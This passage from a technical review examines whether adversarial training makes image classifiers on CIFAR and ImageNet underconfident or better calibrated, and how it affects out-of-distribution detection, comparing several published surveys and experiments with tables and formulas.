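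A more important limitation for image classifiers is that pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not determine how confident a CIFAR-10 classifier will be about a photograph of a house number. To see whether the effect reaches valid images, Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. For ordinarily trained networks, the median factor was 1.5 on MNIST, 8.1 on CIFAR-10, 9.9 on CIFAR-100 and 28.1 on SVHN. They then clipped the pixel values to the permitted range to make the images valid again. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of these images still received a confidence above 95%.

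They repeated the test with networks trained to have low confidence on noise images and on the worst perturbations of them. The median factor rose to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100, so the networks still became confident if the noise was scaled up enough. The training worked much better inside the permitted range, where the share of overconfident predictions fell to 3.4% on CIFAR-10 and zero on CIFAR-100, though it was still 50.2% on SVHN. Ordinary adversarial training includes no such images, so any improvement in the network's confidence on unfamiliar inputs would have to be a side effect of how the training changes its behavior near familiar ones.

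## Surveys of published models: calibration on ordinary test images

In the two-class Gaussian example, adversarial training makes a classifier underconfident on clean images. Three surveys of published models have reached different conclusions about whether this also happens in real networks. Croce and colleagues measured the CIFAR-10 models in the RobustBench library and concluded that robust models are underconfident and therefore worse calibrated than a standard model. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, studied largely the same models and concluded that robust models are less overconfident and better calibrated. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared ImageNet models and got either result, depending on which models they included.

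| Survey | Models compared | Measure | Standard models | Robust models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and colleagues | CIFAR-10: the ℓ∞-robust collection and one standard model | ECE | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Grabinski and colleagues | CIFAR-10: 49 pairs | ECE | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Grabinski and colleagues | CIFAR-100: 17 pairs | ECE | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Hesse and colleagues | ImageNet: three standard and three robust models | ECE | 0.27 | 0.09 |
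| Hesse and colleagues | ImageNet: 11 pairs | Combined error | 0.0056 | 0.0068 |

The first two surveys both report an average ECE of about 0.2 for the robust CIFAR-10 models, but for the standard models, one reports an ECE of 0.04 and the other 0.67.

### The largest ECE that overconfidence can produce

If a classifier is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its mean confidence minus its accuracy. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so this difference cannot exceed the error rate. A model with 95% accuracy can therefore reach an ECE of at most 0.05 through overconfidence. Underconfidence can produce much larger values. With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10%, so the same model could have an ECE of up to 0.85.

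If a model is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, the overconfident bins together add at most the error rate to the ECE. A model whose ECE is above its error rate must therefore be underconfident in some bins.

The standard model in RobustBench has an error rate of 5.2% and an ECE of 3.7%, so it is about 70% as overconfident as it could be at that accuracy. Its ECE is low partly because it makes few mistakes. A robust model with 87% accuracy that gave every prediction 100% confidence would have an ECE of 13%.

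### Underconfidence in the RobustBench models

Croce and colleagues computed the ECE of each model before and after temperature rescaling. They searched temperatures from 0.001 to 1,000, and no model's best temperature was at either end of that range. For most ℓ∞-robust models the best temperature was below 1, so these models were underconfident. This result doesn't depend on the choice of standard model, because it comes from comparing each robust model's confidence with its own accuracy.

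The average ECE of 0.21 is well above the error rate of a typical robust CIFAR-10 model, which is about 13%, so overconfidence alone could not have produced it. If a model with 87% accuracy is underconfident in every bin and has an ECE of 0.21, its mean confidence is 66%.

A model by Pang and colleagues had the highest ECE, 0.70. Its accuracy is about 85%, so its mean confidence must have been close to 15%, just above the minimum of 10%. This is probably due to its architecture, which scales both the image's feature vector and each class's weight vector to length 1, so that their product is a cosine between −1 and 1. Softmax cannot turn ten logits in that range into a confidence above 45% unless the network scales them up first.

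Grabinski and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. They trained the same architecture without adversarial training, and it was also far less confident than the other standard models. The extreme ECE is therefore weak evidence about the effect of adversarial training. Leaving this model out would also lower the mean ECE of the 39 models only from 0.21 to about 0.20.

Temperature rescaling removed much of the difference between the robust models and the standard one, so a large part of the miscalibration came from the scale of the logits. Some of the difference remained, perhaps because a single temperature cannot correct both overconfidence and underconfidence in the same model. A less accurate model may also be harder to calibrate because more of its predictions have intermediate confidence, which can be either too high or too low.

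The only overconfident ℓ∞-robust model was one that Ding and colleagues had trained to maximise the margin (the distance to the decision boundary). The only overconfident ℓ2-robust models were another by Ding and colleagues and one by Rony and colleagues, which Croce and colleagues also describe as maximising the margin. The theoretical argument for underconfidence assumes an attacker with a fixed budget. These methods do not use one, so the exceptions do not contradict the argument, but three models are too few to show that the lack of a fixed budget caused the overconfidence.

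The results for ℓ2-robust models are less clear, partly because the paper describes them in two ways. According to the main text, these models can be better calibrated than the standard model before rescaling, but lose the advantage afterwards. According to the appendix, most of them are underconfident and worse calibrated both before and after rescaling, with one exception at each stage:

- Before rescaling, a model by Engstrom and colleagues had an ECE of 1.41%, against 3.71% for the standard model.
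- After rescaling, a model by Gowal and colleagues had an ECE of 1.00%, against 1.11% for the standard model.

The appendix is more reliable, because the advantage reported in the main text comes from a single model. The second difference is also too small to mean much. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of an accuracy of 95% is 0.22 percentage points, twice the difference between the two ECEs.

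The first exception is less surprising if adversarial training lowers confidence more as the perturbations get stronger. The standard model is almost four points too confident, so training against weak perturbations could bring its confidence down to roughly the right level, while stronger perturbations could push it too low. The ℓ2 budget of 0.5 seems easier to withstand, judging by the best robust accuracy for each budget, but one model is not enough to test this explanation.

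### Pairs with the same architecture

Croce and colleagues had only one standard model for comparison, so differences in architecture may have affected their results. Grabinski and colleagues addressed this by collecting 71 robust models from the ℓ∞ leaderboards and pairing each with a standard model of the same architecture. There were 49 pairs for CIFAR-10, 17 for CIFAR-100 and 5 for ImageNet.

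They trained the standard CIFAR models themselves for 125 epochs (passes through the training images) and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy. They used no outside images, even where the robust model had used some. Their training settings gave poor accuracy on ImageNet, so they took standard ImageNet models from a public library.

The pairs therefore have the same architecture but not the same data or training recipe. This matters because some of the standard CIFAR-10 models are weak. In 30 of the 49 pairs, the standard model's accuracy is between 94% and 96%, but in the other 19 it is below 90%. In ten pairs, the robust model is more accurate on clean images. For example, the most accurate robust model reaches 92.23% with extra data, while its standard partner reaches 87.91%. Other standard networks in the study reached 95%, so the standard models' training recipe probably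 did not suit every variant.

### "Less overconfident" and "underconfident"

Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence, o, as the mean confidence on wrong predictions, and underconfidence, u, as the mean shortfall from 100% confidence on correct predictions. In their view, both should ideally be zero. These definitions differ from the usual ones, which compare confidence with accuracy.

A classifier that makes every prediction with 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its o is 0.80 and its u is 0.20. Both are zero only if the classifier has full confidence in every correct prediction and none in any wrong one. This is a much stronger requirement than calibration, because the classifier would have to recognise every one of its mistakes.

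The two kinds of measure are connected by a simple identity:

$$\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy} = P(\text{wrong})\,o - P(\text{right})\,u$$

A robust model can therefore have a much lower o than a standard model and still be badly underconfident overall. The following numbers are invented, but they produce gaps similar to those in RobustBench:

| | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
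| Accuracy | 95% | 87% |
| Mean confidence when right | 99% | 70% |
| Mean confidence when wrong (o) | 80% | 45% |
| Mean confidence overall | 98% | 67% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | +3 points | −20 points |

The robust model is far less overconfident by Grabinski and colleagues' definition, at 45% instead of 80%, but by the usual definition it is underconfident by 20 points and its calibration is much worse. This difference in definition explains much of the apparent conflict between the two surveys.

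Raising the temperature is also enough to lower o, although the classifier learns nothing from it. A model that gave all ten classes almost equal probabilities would have an o of about 0.10, close to the lowest possible value, but would be useless for deciding which predictions to trust.

Grabinski and colleagues acknowledge that robust models are not always better calibrated, especially on clean data, although they are consistently less overconfident. However, their table of expected calibration errors supports a stronger claim for robust models, with an average of 0.67 for the standard CIFAR-10 models and 0.19 for the robust ones.

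### The ECE of 0.67

The average ECE of 0.67 for standard models is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The accuracies that Grabinski and colleagues list give the standard models in the 49 CIFAR-10 pairs an average error rate of about 8%, so overconfidence could account for an average ECE of at most about 0.08. The rest would have to come from underconfidence, but they present the figure as evidence that standard models are overconfident.

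The definitions of o and u make the problem more precise. On a wrong prediction the distance between the confidence and the outcome is the confidence itself, and on a correct prediction it is the shortfall from 1. Averaging within bins can cancel some of these distances but cannot add to them. The ECE therefore lies between two limits:

$$\big|P(\text{wrong})\,o - P(\text{right})\,u\big| \;\le\; \mathrm{ECE} \;\le\; P(\text{wrong})\,o + P(\text{right})\,u$$

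For a model with 95% accuracy, the first term on the right is at most 0.05. An ECE of 0.67 would therefore require u to be at least 0.65, or a mean confidence of at most about 35% on correct predictions. Using the average accuracy of 92% gives almost the same result. But the plots in the paper show that most standard models have high confidence on both right and wrong predictions. The invented standard model in the table above has limits of 0.03 and 0.05, which are consistent with the value of 0.04 in RobustBench.

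Several explanations are possible, but none has been confirmed. The standard models had a weight decay of 0.01, which is 20 times the value Grabinski and colleagues used in some of their own adversarial training runs. Weight decay keeps a network's weights small, so this setting might have made the logits small too, but then the plots would show low confidence.

An error in the calculation seems more likely. The reported ECE of the standard models hardly changes under attack (0.67 on clean images and 0.68 under PGD), although their accuracy collapses. When a model gets everything wrong, its ECE equals its mean confidence, so perhaps the clean figure was also calculated only from wrong predictions. But the same mistake would have affected the robust models, and their value of 0.19 is close to the 0.21 that Croce and colleagues found. Although the cause remains unknown, the clean figure of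 0.67 should not count as evidence that standard models are badly overconfident.

On CIFAR-100, neither group was clearly better calibrated. The average ECE on clean images was 0.308 for the standard models and 0.296 for the robust ones, with standard deviations of 0.126 and 0.172. Here too, the standard models' average ECE is higher than their error rate of about 27%, so overconfidence cannot explain all of their miscalibration.

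### Confidence as a warning of mistakes

A user who sends doubtful cases to a human mainly needs mistakes to have lower confidence than correct predictions. AUROC can measure this as the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen mistake by the same model.

On clean CIFAR-10 images, Grabinski and colleagues found very similar average curves for robust and standard models. In the individual comparisons that they report, the standard models did better. A standard PreActResNet-18, a small convolutional network, reached 0.896, while an adversarially trained version reached 0.852. For the larger WideResNet-28-10 the values were 0.933 and 0.885. So there is no sign that the lower confidence of robust models makes their mistakes on clean images easier to spot. (Some robust models with modified pooling or activation functions came closer to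 the standard ones.)

Lower confidence is more useful when accuracy falls. Grabinski and colleagues also tested the models on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. On these images, the robust models were much less confident in their mistakes than the standard models. The robust models' confidence also separated right from wrong predictions better on average, but not when the corruption was fog or a change in brightness, contrast or saturation.

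*Do adversarial defenses improve the robustness of DNNs?*, a blog post, compares three networks based on ResNet-18 and shows that their ranking by calibration can reverse when the test images are rotated. One network had standard training, one was trained with PGD, and the third had adversarial training that included images generated by a diffusion model. On clean CIFAR-10 images, both robust networks had a higher ECE than the standard one, and the network trained with generated images had the highest. When the author rotated the images, the standard network's ECE rose, while the network trained with generated images was well calibrated at every angle above 30 degrees.

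An underconfident model can become better calibrated when its accuracy falls. For example, if a robust model's mean confidence stays at 67% while its accuracy drops from 87% to 67% on rotated images, its mean confidence now matches its accuracy. This improvement doesn't mean that the model has detected the rotation. The blog post tests only one network of each kind, which is too few to show how common this pattern is.

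### ImageNet: the choice of standard model

Hesse and colleagues evaluated 326 ImageNet models on nine properties, including calibration. They first reproduced the earlier finding with models similar to the ImageNet models of Grabinski and colleagues. They compared standard versions of ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50-2 with robust versions by Salman and colleagues. The standard models had an average ECE of 0.2722 and the robust ones 0.0876.

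The standard models cannot have been simply overconfident, so this result is not clear independent support for the claim that adversarial training cures overconfidence. In the list of 326 models, the standard versions of these three networks have accuracies of 70%, 76% and 78%, so their average error rate is about 25%. The more accurate versions that Grabinski and colleagues list have an average error rate of 23%. The standard models' average ECE of 27% exceeds both error rates, so at least some of them must have made underconfident predictions.

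The paper does not identify the exact files behind the figure of 0.2722, but they are probably not the standard versions in the main survey. Elsewhere, Hesse and colleagues report an average ECE of 0.0396 for five standard ResNets, including ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. If the 0.2722 average included those same two files, WideResNet-50-2 would need an ECE of at least 0.62. That is implausible because its calibration in the main survey is almost the same as that of ResNet-50.

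A more likely explanation is that the comparison used newer weights for some networks. Public model libraries offer several sets of weights for the same architecture, and recent training recipes often lower confidence. Grabinski and colleagues report an accuracy of 76.13% for their standard ResNet-50 in one table and 80.37% in another, so they may have used two sets of weights. If a newer recipe made the standard models underconfident, the comparison provides little evidence about overconfidence in ordinary training.

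Hesse and colleagues used a combined calibration error for their main comparison. It is the geometric mean of the usual ECE with 15 bins and the adaptive calibration error. The adaptive error considers the probability of every class, not just the predicted one, and adjusts the bins to the data. It averages the gap between accuracy and confidence over all classes and bins.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and nearly all of them have probabilities close to zero for any given image. This makes both the adaptive error and the combined error very small. A standard ResNet-152 has an ECE of about 0.05 and a combined error of 0.0023, which implies an adaptive error of about 0.0001. A combined error of 0.0056 therefore does not mean that confidence and accuracy differ by only half a percentage point. Like the ECE, the combined error does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

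Across 11 pairs of standard and adversarially trained models, the average combined error rose from 0.0056 to 0.0068. The evidence for a real difference is weak, since the p-value was below 0.2 but not below 0.1. Splitting the pairs by architecture, using the values for the individual models, shows where the rise came from:

| Architecture | Pairs | Standard models | Adversarially trained models |
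|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50-2 | 2 | 0.0022 | 0.0032 |
| ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional design) | 6 | 0.0078 | 0.0074 |
| Vision transformers | 3 | 0.0036 | 0.0079 |
| All | 11 | 0.0056 | 0.0068 |

The three transformer pairs account for the whole increase. The average error of the eight convolutional pairs is 0.0064 with or without adversarial training. Three pairs are too few to conclude that adversarial training harms transformers in particular, especially because the 11 pairs include only nine different standard models.

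The robust ConvNeXts and transformers all have calibration errors between 0.0069 and 0.0083, while their standard counterparts range from 0.0030 to 0.0089. So whether adversarial training seems to help or harm calibration depends mostly on how well calibrated the standard model was.

Across all 326 models, Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation between adversarial robustness and calibration error (rank correlation 0.07, p = 0.23). This is limited evidence about adversarial training, because most of the models had not been adversarially trained. The robustness measure is also a problem because it combines accuracy under a one-step attack and under ten-step PGD, each divided by clean accuracy.

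By this measure, models trained for 600 epochs with an improved but non-adversarial recipe had an average robustness of 0.47, close to the 0.52 of the adversarially trained models. Under AutoAttack, the averages were 0.05 and 0.68, respectively. So a stronger attack almost completely defeats many of the models that count as robust in the correlation. Hesse and colleagues repeated the analysis with AutoAttack and found that their statistically significant conclusions still held, but hardly any standard model had much accuracy left to compare under that attack.

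### Accuracy, data and training recipe

Robust CIFAR-10 models are less confident than their lower accuracy alone would explain. In the 49 model pairs of Grabinski and colleagues, the standard models average 92.2% clean accuracy and the robust ones 86.9%. If both groups were calibrated, the robust models would be about five points less confident on average. But the average confidence of robust models in RobustBench is typically about 20 points below their accuracy.

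Extra training data does not sufficiently explain the low confidence either, because many of the RobustBench models used none, yet only one ℓ∞-robust model was overconfident. One minor feature of the training recipes is unlikely to have lowered confidence in all the others. These results and the theory make adversarial training with a fixed budget the most plausible common cause.

The size of adversarial training's effect on calibration is much less certain. Many of the strongest robust models also use techniques such as early stopping, which ends training before the network fits the training images too closely, and averaging the weights over the course of training. Some recipes use label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class a probability somewhat below 1. A survey of finished models cannot separate the effects of these techniques from the effect of adversarial training.

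The ImageNet results show how large the influence of a recipe can be. Hesse and colleagues include several versions of ResNet-50 that differ mainly in training:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Combined calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76% | 0.0021 |
| Improved recipe, 300 epochs | 80% | 0.0027 |
| Improved recipe, 600 epochs | 80% | 0.0034 |
| Adversarial | 64% | 0.0037 |
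| Improved recipe, 100 epochs | 78% | 0.0063 |
| Pre-training without labels, then fine-tuning | 78% | 0.0201 |

The adversarially trained version is worse calibrated than the ordinary one, but better than two other versions trained without attacked images. Switching from the standard recipe to pre-training without labels raised the calibration error almost tenfold, while adversarial training less than doubled it. Comparing models that also differ in training recipe could easily make the effect of adversarial training look too large, too small or reversed.

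The same difficulty affects newer kinds of robust model. Vision-language models such as CLIP classify an image by comparing it with written class names. In 24 comparisons by Hesse and colleagues, such models had an average combined error of 0.0337, against 0.0044 for standard models with corresponding architectures. None of this difference comes from adversarial training. The calibration of a CLIP model fine-tuned against attacks should therefore be compared with that of the original CLIP, because almost any version of CLIP would look badly calibrated next to an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

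## Model comparisons and training experiments: detecting out-of-distribution images

Croce and colleagues also tested how well the confidence of the RobustBench models separates CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100, SVHN and texture images. The ℓ∞-robust models were generally worse at this than standard models, while the ℓ2-robust models were about as good. Extra training data improved detection after standard training but not after robust training.

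The Gaussian examples gave no general reason to expect this result. The survey cannot explain it either, because its models differ in many other ways and it used only confidence, the score that adversarial training changes most directly. A robust network might still contain enough information to recognise that an image is unfamiliar, even if its confidence no longer reflects this. Other studies have kept the architecture fixed, varied the training and tried detectors that don't rely on confidence.

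### One architecture, two kinds of training

Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. The adversarial training used the usual ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255. They then tested detection with 1,000 images from each of six sources: MNIST handwritten digits, photographs from the object recognition dataset VOC12, ImageNet photographs, random internet photographs, and two kinds of random noise. None of the sources shared classes with CIFAR-10.

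Four of their detectors depend on the classifier:

- ODIN uses confidence, but first divides the logits by a temperature and alters the image slightly to raise the confidence.
- The Mahalanobis detector uses the network's features, the numbers that its inner layers compute from an image. It measures how far an image's features lie from those typical of the nearest class.
- Outlier Exposure and Network Agnostophobia add OOD images to the training and teach the classifier to be uncertain about them. (The RATIO method of Augustin and colleagues goes further and also perturbs these images during training.)

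The table gives false positive rates, in percent, when the detector is set to accept 95% of familiar images. The first number in each cell is for standard training and the second for adversarial training.

| Detector | MNIST | VOC12 | ImageNet | Internet photographs | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 28.2 → 77.9 | 17.8 → 65.3 | 24.7 → 72.8 | 30.3 → 70.9 | 13.3 → 99.9 | 12.1 → 100.0 |
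| Network Agnostophobia | 15.6 → 55.2 | 25.3 → 61.4 | 22.2 → 58.6 | 14.0 → 52.9 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 8.9 → 9.4 | 10.8 → 63.5 | 7.3 → 46.0 | 76.5 → 73.1 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Outlier Exposure | 18.5 → 71.9 | 23.4 → 68.7 | 31.1 → 68.6 | 24.6 → 57.6 | 0.0 → 93.7 | 0.0 → 99.9 |

Adversarial training raised the false positive rate in 19 of the 24 cases and lowered it in one. On the VOC12 and ImageNet photographs, the rate at least doubled for every detector.

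Song and colleagues trained only one network of each kind, so some of the difference could be chance. Their results for a second standard architecture, DenseNet, show roughly how much the rates vary for other reasons. On VOC12 and ImageNet photographs, switching to DenseNet changed the rates by less than 9 percentage points, whereas adversarial training raised them by at least 36. The rates for noise images vary far more. Outlier Exposure accepted none of the Gaussian noise images with the standard WideResNet but 99.5% of them with the standard DenseNet. A network probably gives all noise images of one kind nearly the same score, so a threshold accepts either all of them or none. The large effects on noise in the table are therefore weak evidence about adversarial training, but the effects on photographs are unlikely to be chance.

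### Detection at different perturbation budgets

If adversarial training causes the deterioration, stronger adversarial training should cause more of it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, tested eight ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different ℓ2 budgets. Small budgets made little difference to detection. At ε = 1, the error of the detector that uses plain confidence was 15.32% higher than for the standard model. (Judging by the paper's other comparisons, this means percentage points.)

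Their error measure reflects classification accuracy as well as OOD detection. They set the threshold to accept 99% of the training images that the model classifies correctly. The detector then makes an error when it rejects a test image that the model classifies correctly, or accepts one that the model gets wrong. Four of the eight test sets contain new classes. The other four contain familiar ImageNet classes, some with added noise or blur, or drawn as cartoons and sketches. A model can therefore get a worse result than another that flags new classes equally well, because it confidently misclassifies more images of familiar classes.

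Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured OOD detection separately and on a larger scale. They tested 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, using 21 detectors and eight OOD datasets. Two of the datasets contain objects similar to those in ImageNet (near-OOD), three contain less similar photographs or textures, two contain small greyscale images of digits or clothing, and one contains synthetic images that imitate problems such as a faulty sensor. They did not attack any of the images. They retuned any adjustable detector settings for each model, because the defaults usually suit standard training.

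Fifteen of the models form a series from the same source, with ten ℓ2 budgets and five ℓ∞ budgets. One of the ℓ2 budgets is zero, which makes that model a standard model and the natural one to compare with the others. The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) gives these results, averaged over all detectors and OOD datasets:

| Budget in training | Clean accuracy | ECE | AUROC | False positive rate |
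|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 0 | 75.90% | 3.50% | 88.90% | 42.27% |
| ℓ2, 0.01 | 75.69% | 3.02% | 88.50% | 44.42% |
| ℓ2, 0.03 | 75.88% | 2.80% | 88.37% | 44.96% |
| ℓ2, 0.05 | 75.58% | 2.68% | 88.86% | 42.97% |
| ℓ2, 0.1 | 74.86% | 2.21% | 88.53% | 44.48% |
| ℓ2, 0.25 | 74.15% | 1.79% | 87.90% | 46.97% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 73.22% | 1.58% | 87.50% | 48.06% |
| ℓ2, 1 | 70.50% | 3.35% | 85.99% | 51.61% |
| ℓ2, 3 | 62.86% | 9.06% | 79.85% | 65.71% |
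| ℓ2, 5 | 56.15% | 12.65% | 74.45% | 71.33% |
| ℓ∞, 0.5/255 | 73.75% | 1.23% | 87.25% | 48.39% |
| ℓ∞, 1/255 | 72.13% | 2.78% | 85.86% | 53.04% |
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 69.13% | 4.80% | 83.42% | 58.99% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 63.94% | 8.92% | 80.26% | 65.47% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.55% | 13.28% | 70.62% | 73.24% |

Up to an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the AUROC varies by about half a point with no clear trend, so differences of that size mean little. Beyond that, detection gets steadily worse as the budget grows. At 4/255, the usual ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet, the AUROC is 8.6 points lower than without adversarial training, and the false positive rate rises from 42% to 65%. These results are the best evidence that adversarial training itself impairs detection, because the architecture and dataset stay the same and the harm grows with the budget for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training.

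The size of the harm depends on the measure. At an ℓ2 budget of 1, the AUROC falls by only 2.9 points, but the false positive rate at 95% acceptance rises by 9.3. Zhu and colleagues found a larger increase of 15.32 points at the same budget with an even stricter threshold, though they also used different test images and a single detector. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it understates the problem for a user who wants to keep nearly all familiar images.

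The series may also explain why the ℓ2-robust models in RobustBench did better than the ℓ∞-robust ones. Among models with similar accuracy, the kind of budget makes little difference. For example, the model with the ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and the one with the ℓ2 budget of 3 have accuracies of 64% and 63%, and both have an AUROC of about 80%. In Bunzel's comparison, robust CIFAR-10 models lost about half as much accuracy at the usual ℓ2 budget as at the usual ℓ∞ budget. The usual ℓ2 budget thus seems milder, and milder adversarial training harms detection less.

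### Accuracy and detection

In the series, detection gets worse as clean accuracy falls. Across their whole collection, Krumpl and colleagues found this relationship only up to the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, 76.19%. Most models below that level are adversarially trained, and the rank correlation between their accuracy and detection performance is 0.38. Above that level, the correlation is −0.08.

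A correlation of 0.38 seems low for such a regular table, probably because Krumpl and colleagues calculated it from the separate results for each detector and kind of OOD image, which vary enormously. Across the 15 models in the table, the rank correlation between accuracy and average AUROC is 0.96.

This relationship could arise without any change in how the model treats unfamiliar images. Detectors based on confidence tend to give low scores to familiar images that the model misclassifies. AUROC counts these images as familiar, so it penalises the detector for flagging them. A less accurate model has more of them. Krumpl and colleagues measured how strongly this affects three detectors, on average over all 56 models:

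| Detector | AUROC for correctly classified against OOD images | AUROC for misclassified against OOD images | AUROC for correctly classified against misclassified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 90.72% | 67.70% | 84.75% |
| KNN | 89.13% | 83.96% | 63.15% |
| GRAM | 89.67% | 89.66% | 50.03% |

KNN measures the distance between an image's features and the nearest features of training images. GRAM checks whether features in several layers occur together as they do for training images. GRAM works equally well on correctly classified and misclassified images, so it can't be used to detect misclassifications.

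Since AUROC is an average over pairs of images, its overall value follows from the accuracy a and the values for the two groups:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = a \cdot \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\cdot \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{misclassified}}$$

With the table's values for confidence, the AUROC is 85.2% at an accuracy of 75.90% and 82.4% at 63.94%. Going from no adversarial training to the ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 would therefore lower the AUROC by 2.8 points through the additional mistakes alone. For the average detector, the gap between the two groups is only about 10 points, so the drop would be 1.2 points. The average AUROC actually fell by 8.6 points.

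This calculation is rough because the gap may be larger in the robust models than in the whole collection. But the gap would have to be 72 points to account for the entire fall, which would mean the detectors ranked misclassified familiar images far below OOD ones. Krumpl and colleagues also found that the AUROC for correctly classified images alone rises with accuracy in the same range. Robust models are therefore worse at distinguishing OOD images even from the familiar images they classify correctly.

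Models with other kinds of training show that low accuracy doesn't always go with equally poor detection:

| Training | Clean accuracy | AUROC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters left at random values | 74.87% | 79.83% | 66.16% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 69.13% | 83.42% | 58.99% |
| Pre-training without labels (MoCo v3, 100 epochs) | 68.99% | 84.11% | 50.33% |
| Images with added noise | 67.26% | 84.24% | 53.83% |
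| Adversarial, ℓ2 3 | 62.86% | 79.85% | 65.71% |
| Images repainted in artistic styles | 60.22% | 84.65% | 47.16% |

At about 69% accuracy, the adversarially trained model has almost the same AUROC as a model pre-trained without labels, though its false positive rate is nearly 9 points higher. The model trained on repainted images is less accurate on ordinary photographs than the one with an ℓ2 budget of 3, perhaps because it never saw any in training, but its AUROC is almost 5 points higher. The model with random filters is nearly as accurate as a standard ResNet-50 but detects OOD images no better than the one with an ℓ2 budget of 3. Each comparison involves only one or two models, but together they suggest that accuracy is a poor predictor of OOD detection when models are trained differently.

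Whether a detector should flag misclassified images depends on its purpose. A hospital that wants a radiologist to see every doubtful scan would benefit if the detector also caught the classifier's mistakes. Zhu and colleagues make this argument and show that the choice can change which detector does better. On a standard ResNet-50, plain confidence had a false positive rate 27.54 points higher than that of GradNorm, a detector based on gradients, when all ImageNet validation images counted as familiar, but 16.55 points lower when only the correctly classified ones did.

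### Compressed confidence

Robust models are usually less confident on familiar images, which could bring the scores of these images closer to those of OOD images. But lower confidence harms detection only if it makes more OOD images score higher than familiar ones.

The results for individual detectors suggest that this happens. In the accuracy range where most models are adversarially trained, Krumpl and colleagues found that confidence-based detectors deteriorated steeply as accuracy fell, while KNN and another distance-based detector, fDBD, deteriorated only modestly. If the damage were entirely in the features, the distance-based detectors should deteriorate steeply too. Misclassified images affect confidence more than KNN and explain some of the difference, but the calculation above suggests they explain only a minor part.

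Further support comes from training methods that lower confidence without any attack. MixUp blends pairs of training images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. The newer training recipe of the TorchVision library combines both with label smoothing and other changes. Krumpl and colleagues used the largest logit to detect photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals, and got these results:

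| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | ECE | False positive rate on iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.19% | 3.62% | 30.62% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 20.40% | 57.70% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 18.79% | 70.93% |
| TorchVision, newer recipe | 80.92% | 41.27% | 77.52% |

The newer TorchVision model has an error rate of 19%, so an ECE of 41% can only come from underconfidence. It is the most accurate of the 56 models, but its average AUROC over all detectors and datasets is 74.33%, about the same as that of the adversarially trained model with 56% accuracy. Poor detection is therefore not peculiar to adversarial training. (The result also makes it more plausible that newer weights caused the surprisingly poor calibration of some standard ImageNet models in the comparison by Hesse and colleagues.)

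Krumpl and colleagues found that these recipes also make the features vary less from image to image and bring many more of them close to zero. The comparison therefore cannot show that low confidence alone causes the poor detection. They did not publish a similar analysis for the adversarially trained models.

A change in the scale of the logits does not fully explain the harm. ODIN already divides the logits by a temperature, yet in the experiment by Song and colleagues its false positive rate on VOC12 photographs rose from 17.8% to 65.3%. ODIN may also work less well on robust models because it relies on small changes to the image that affect familiar images more than OOD ones, and adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to small changes.

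Better calibration doesn't guarantee better detection. As the ℓ2 budget rises from 0 to 0.5, the ECE falls from 3.50% to 1.58%, but the AUROC also falls, from 88.90% to 87.50%. At larger budgets, calibration and detection both get worse. This explains why Krumpl and colleagues found a correlation between ECE and AUROC among adversarially trained models (−0.33), but little or none among models trained in other ways.

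In this series, ECE is lowest at intermediate budgets, as expected if weak adversarial training corrects overconfidence and strong adversarial training makes the model underconfident. This could also explain why the ℓ2-robust RobustBench model was better calibrated than the standard one. The pattern does not prove this explanation, because ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

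### Changes in the features

Adversarial training could also remove information that would show an image is unfamiliar, as in the Gaussian example with two features. Rescaling the output cannot restore this information. Real images may contain fine details that are easy to manipulate but also help distinguish familiar objects from similar unfamiliar ones.

Song and colleagues looked for such a change in the last convolutional layer of their two networks using t-SNE, a method that places images with similar features close together on a two-dimensional map. The CIFAR-10 images were clearly separate from the OOD images with standard training, but the two groups overlapped considerably with adversarial training. Song and colleagues concluded that robust features are less useful for distinguishing OOD images.

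A t-SNE map can distort distances, and its appearance depends on the settings, so the overlap is at most suggestive. The Mahalanobis detector provides more direct evidence because it uses features and ignores confidence, so compressed confidence cannot explain its results. Its false positive rate rose from 10.8% to 63.5% on VOC12 photographs and from 7.3% to 46.0% on ImageNet photographs. The rate hardly changed on MNIST digits, which look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs. Adversarial training seems to have removed finer distinctions between photographs while keeping coarse ones, although two networks are not enough to establish a general rule.

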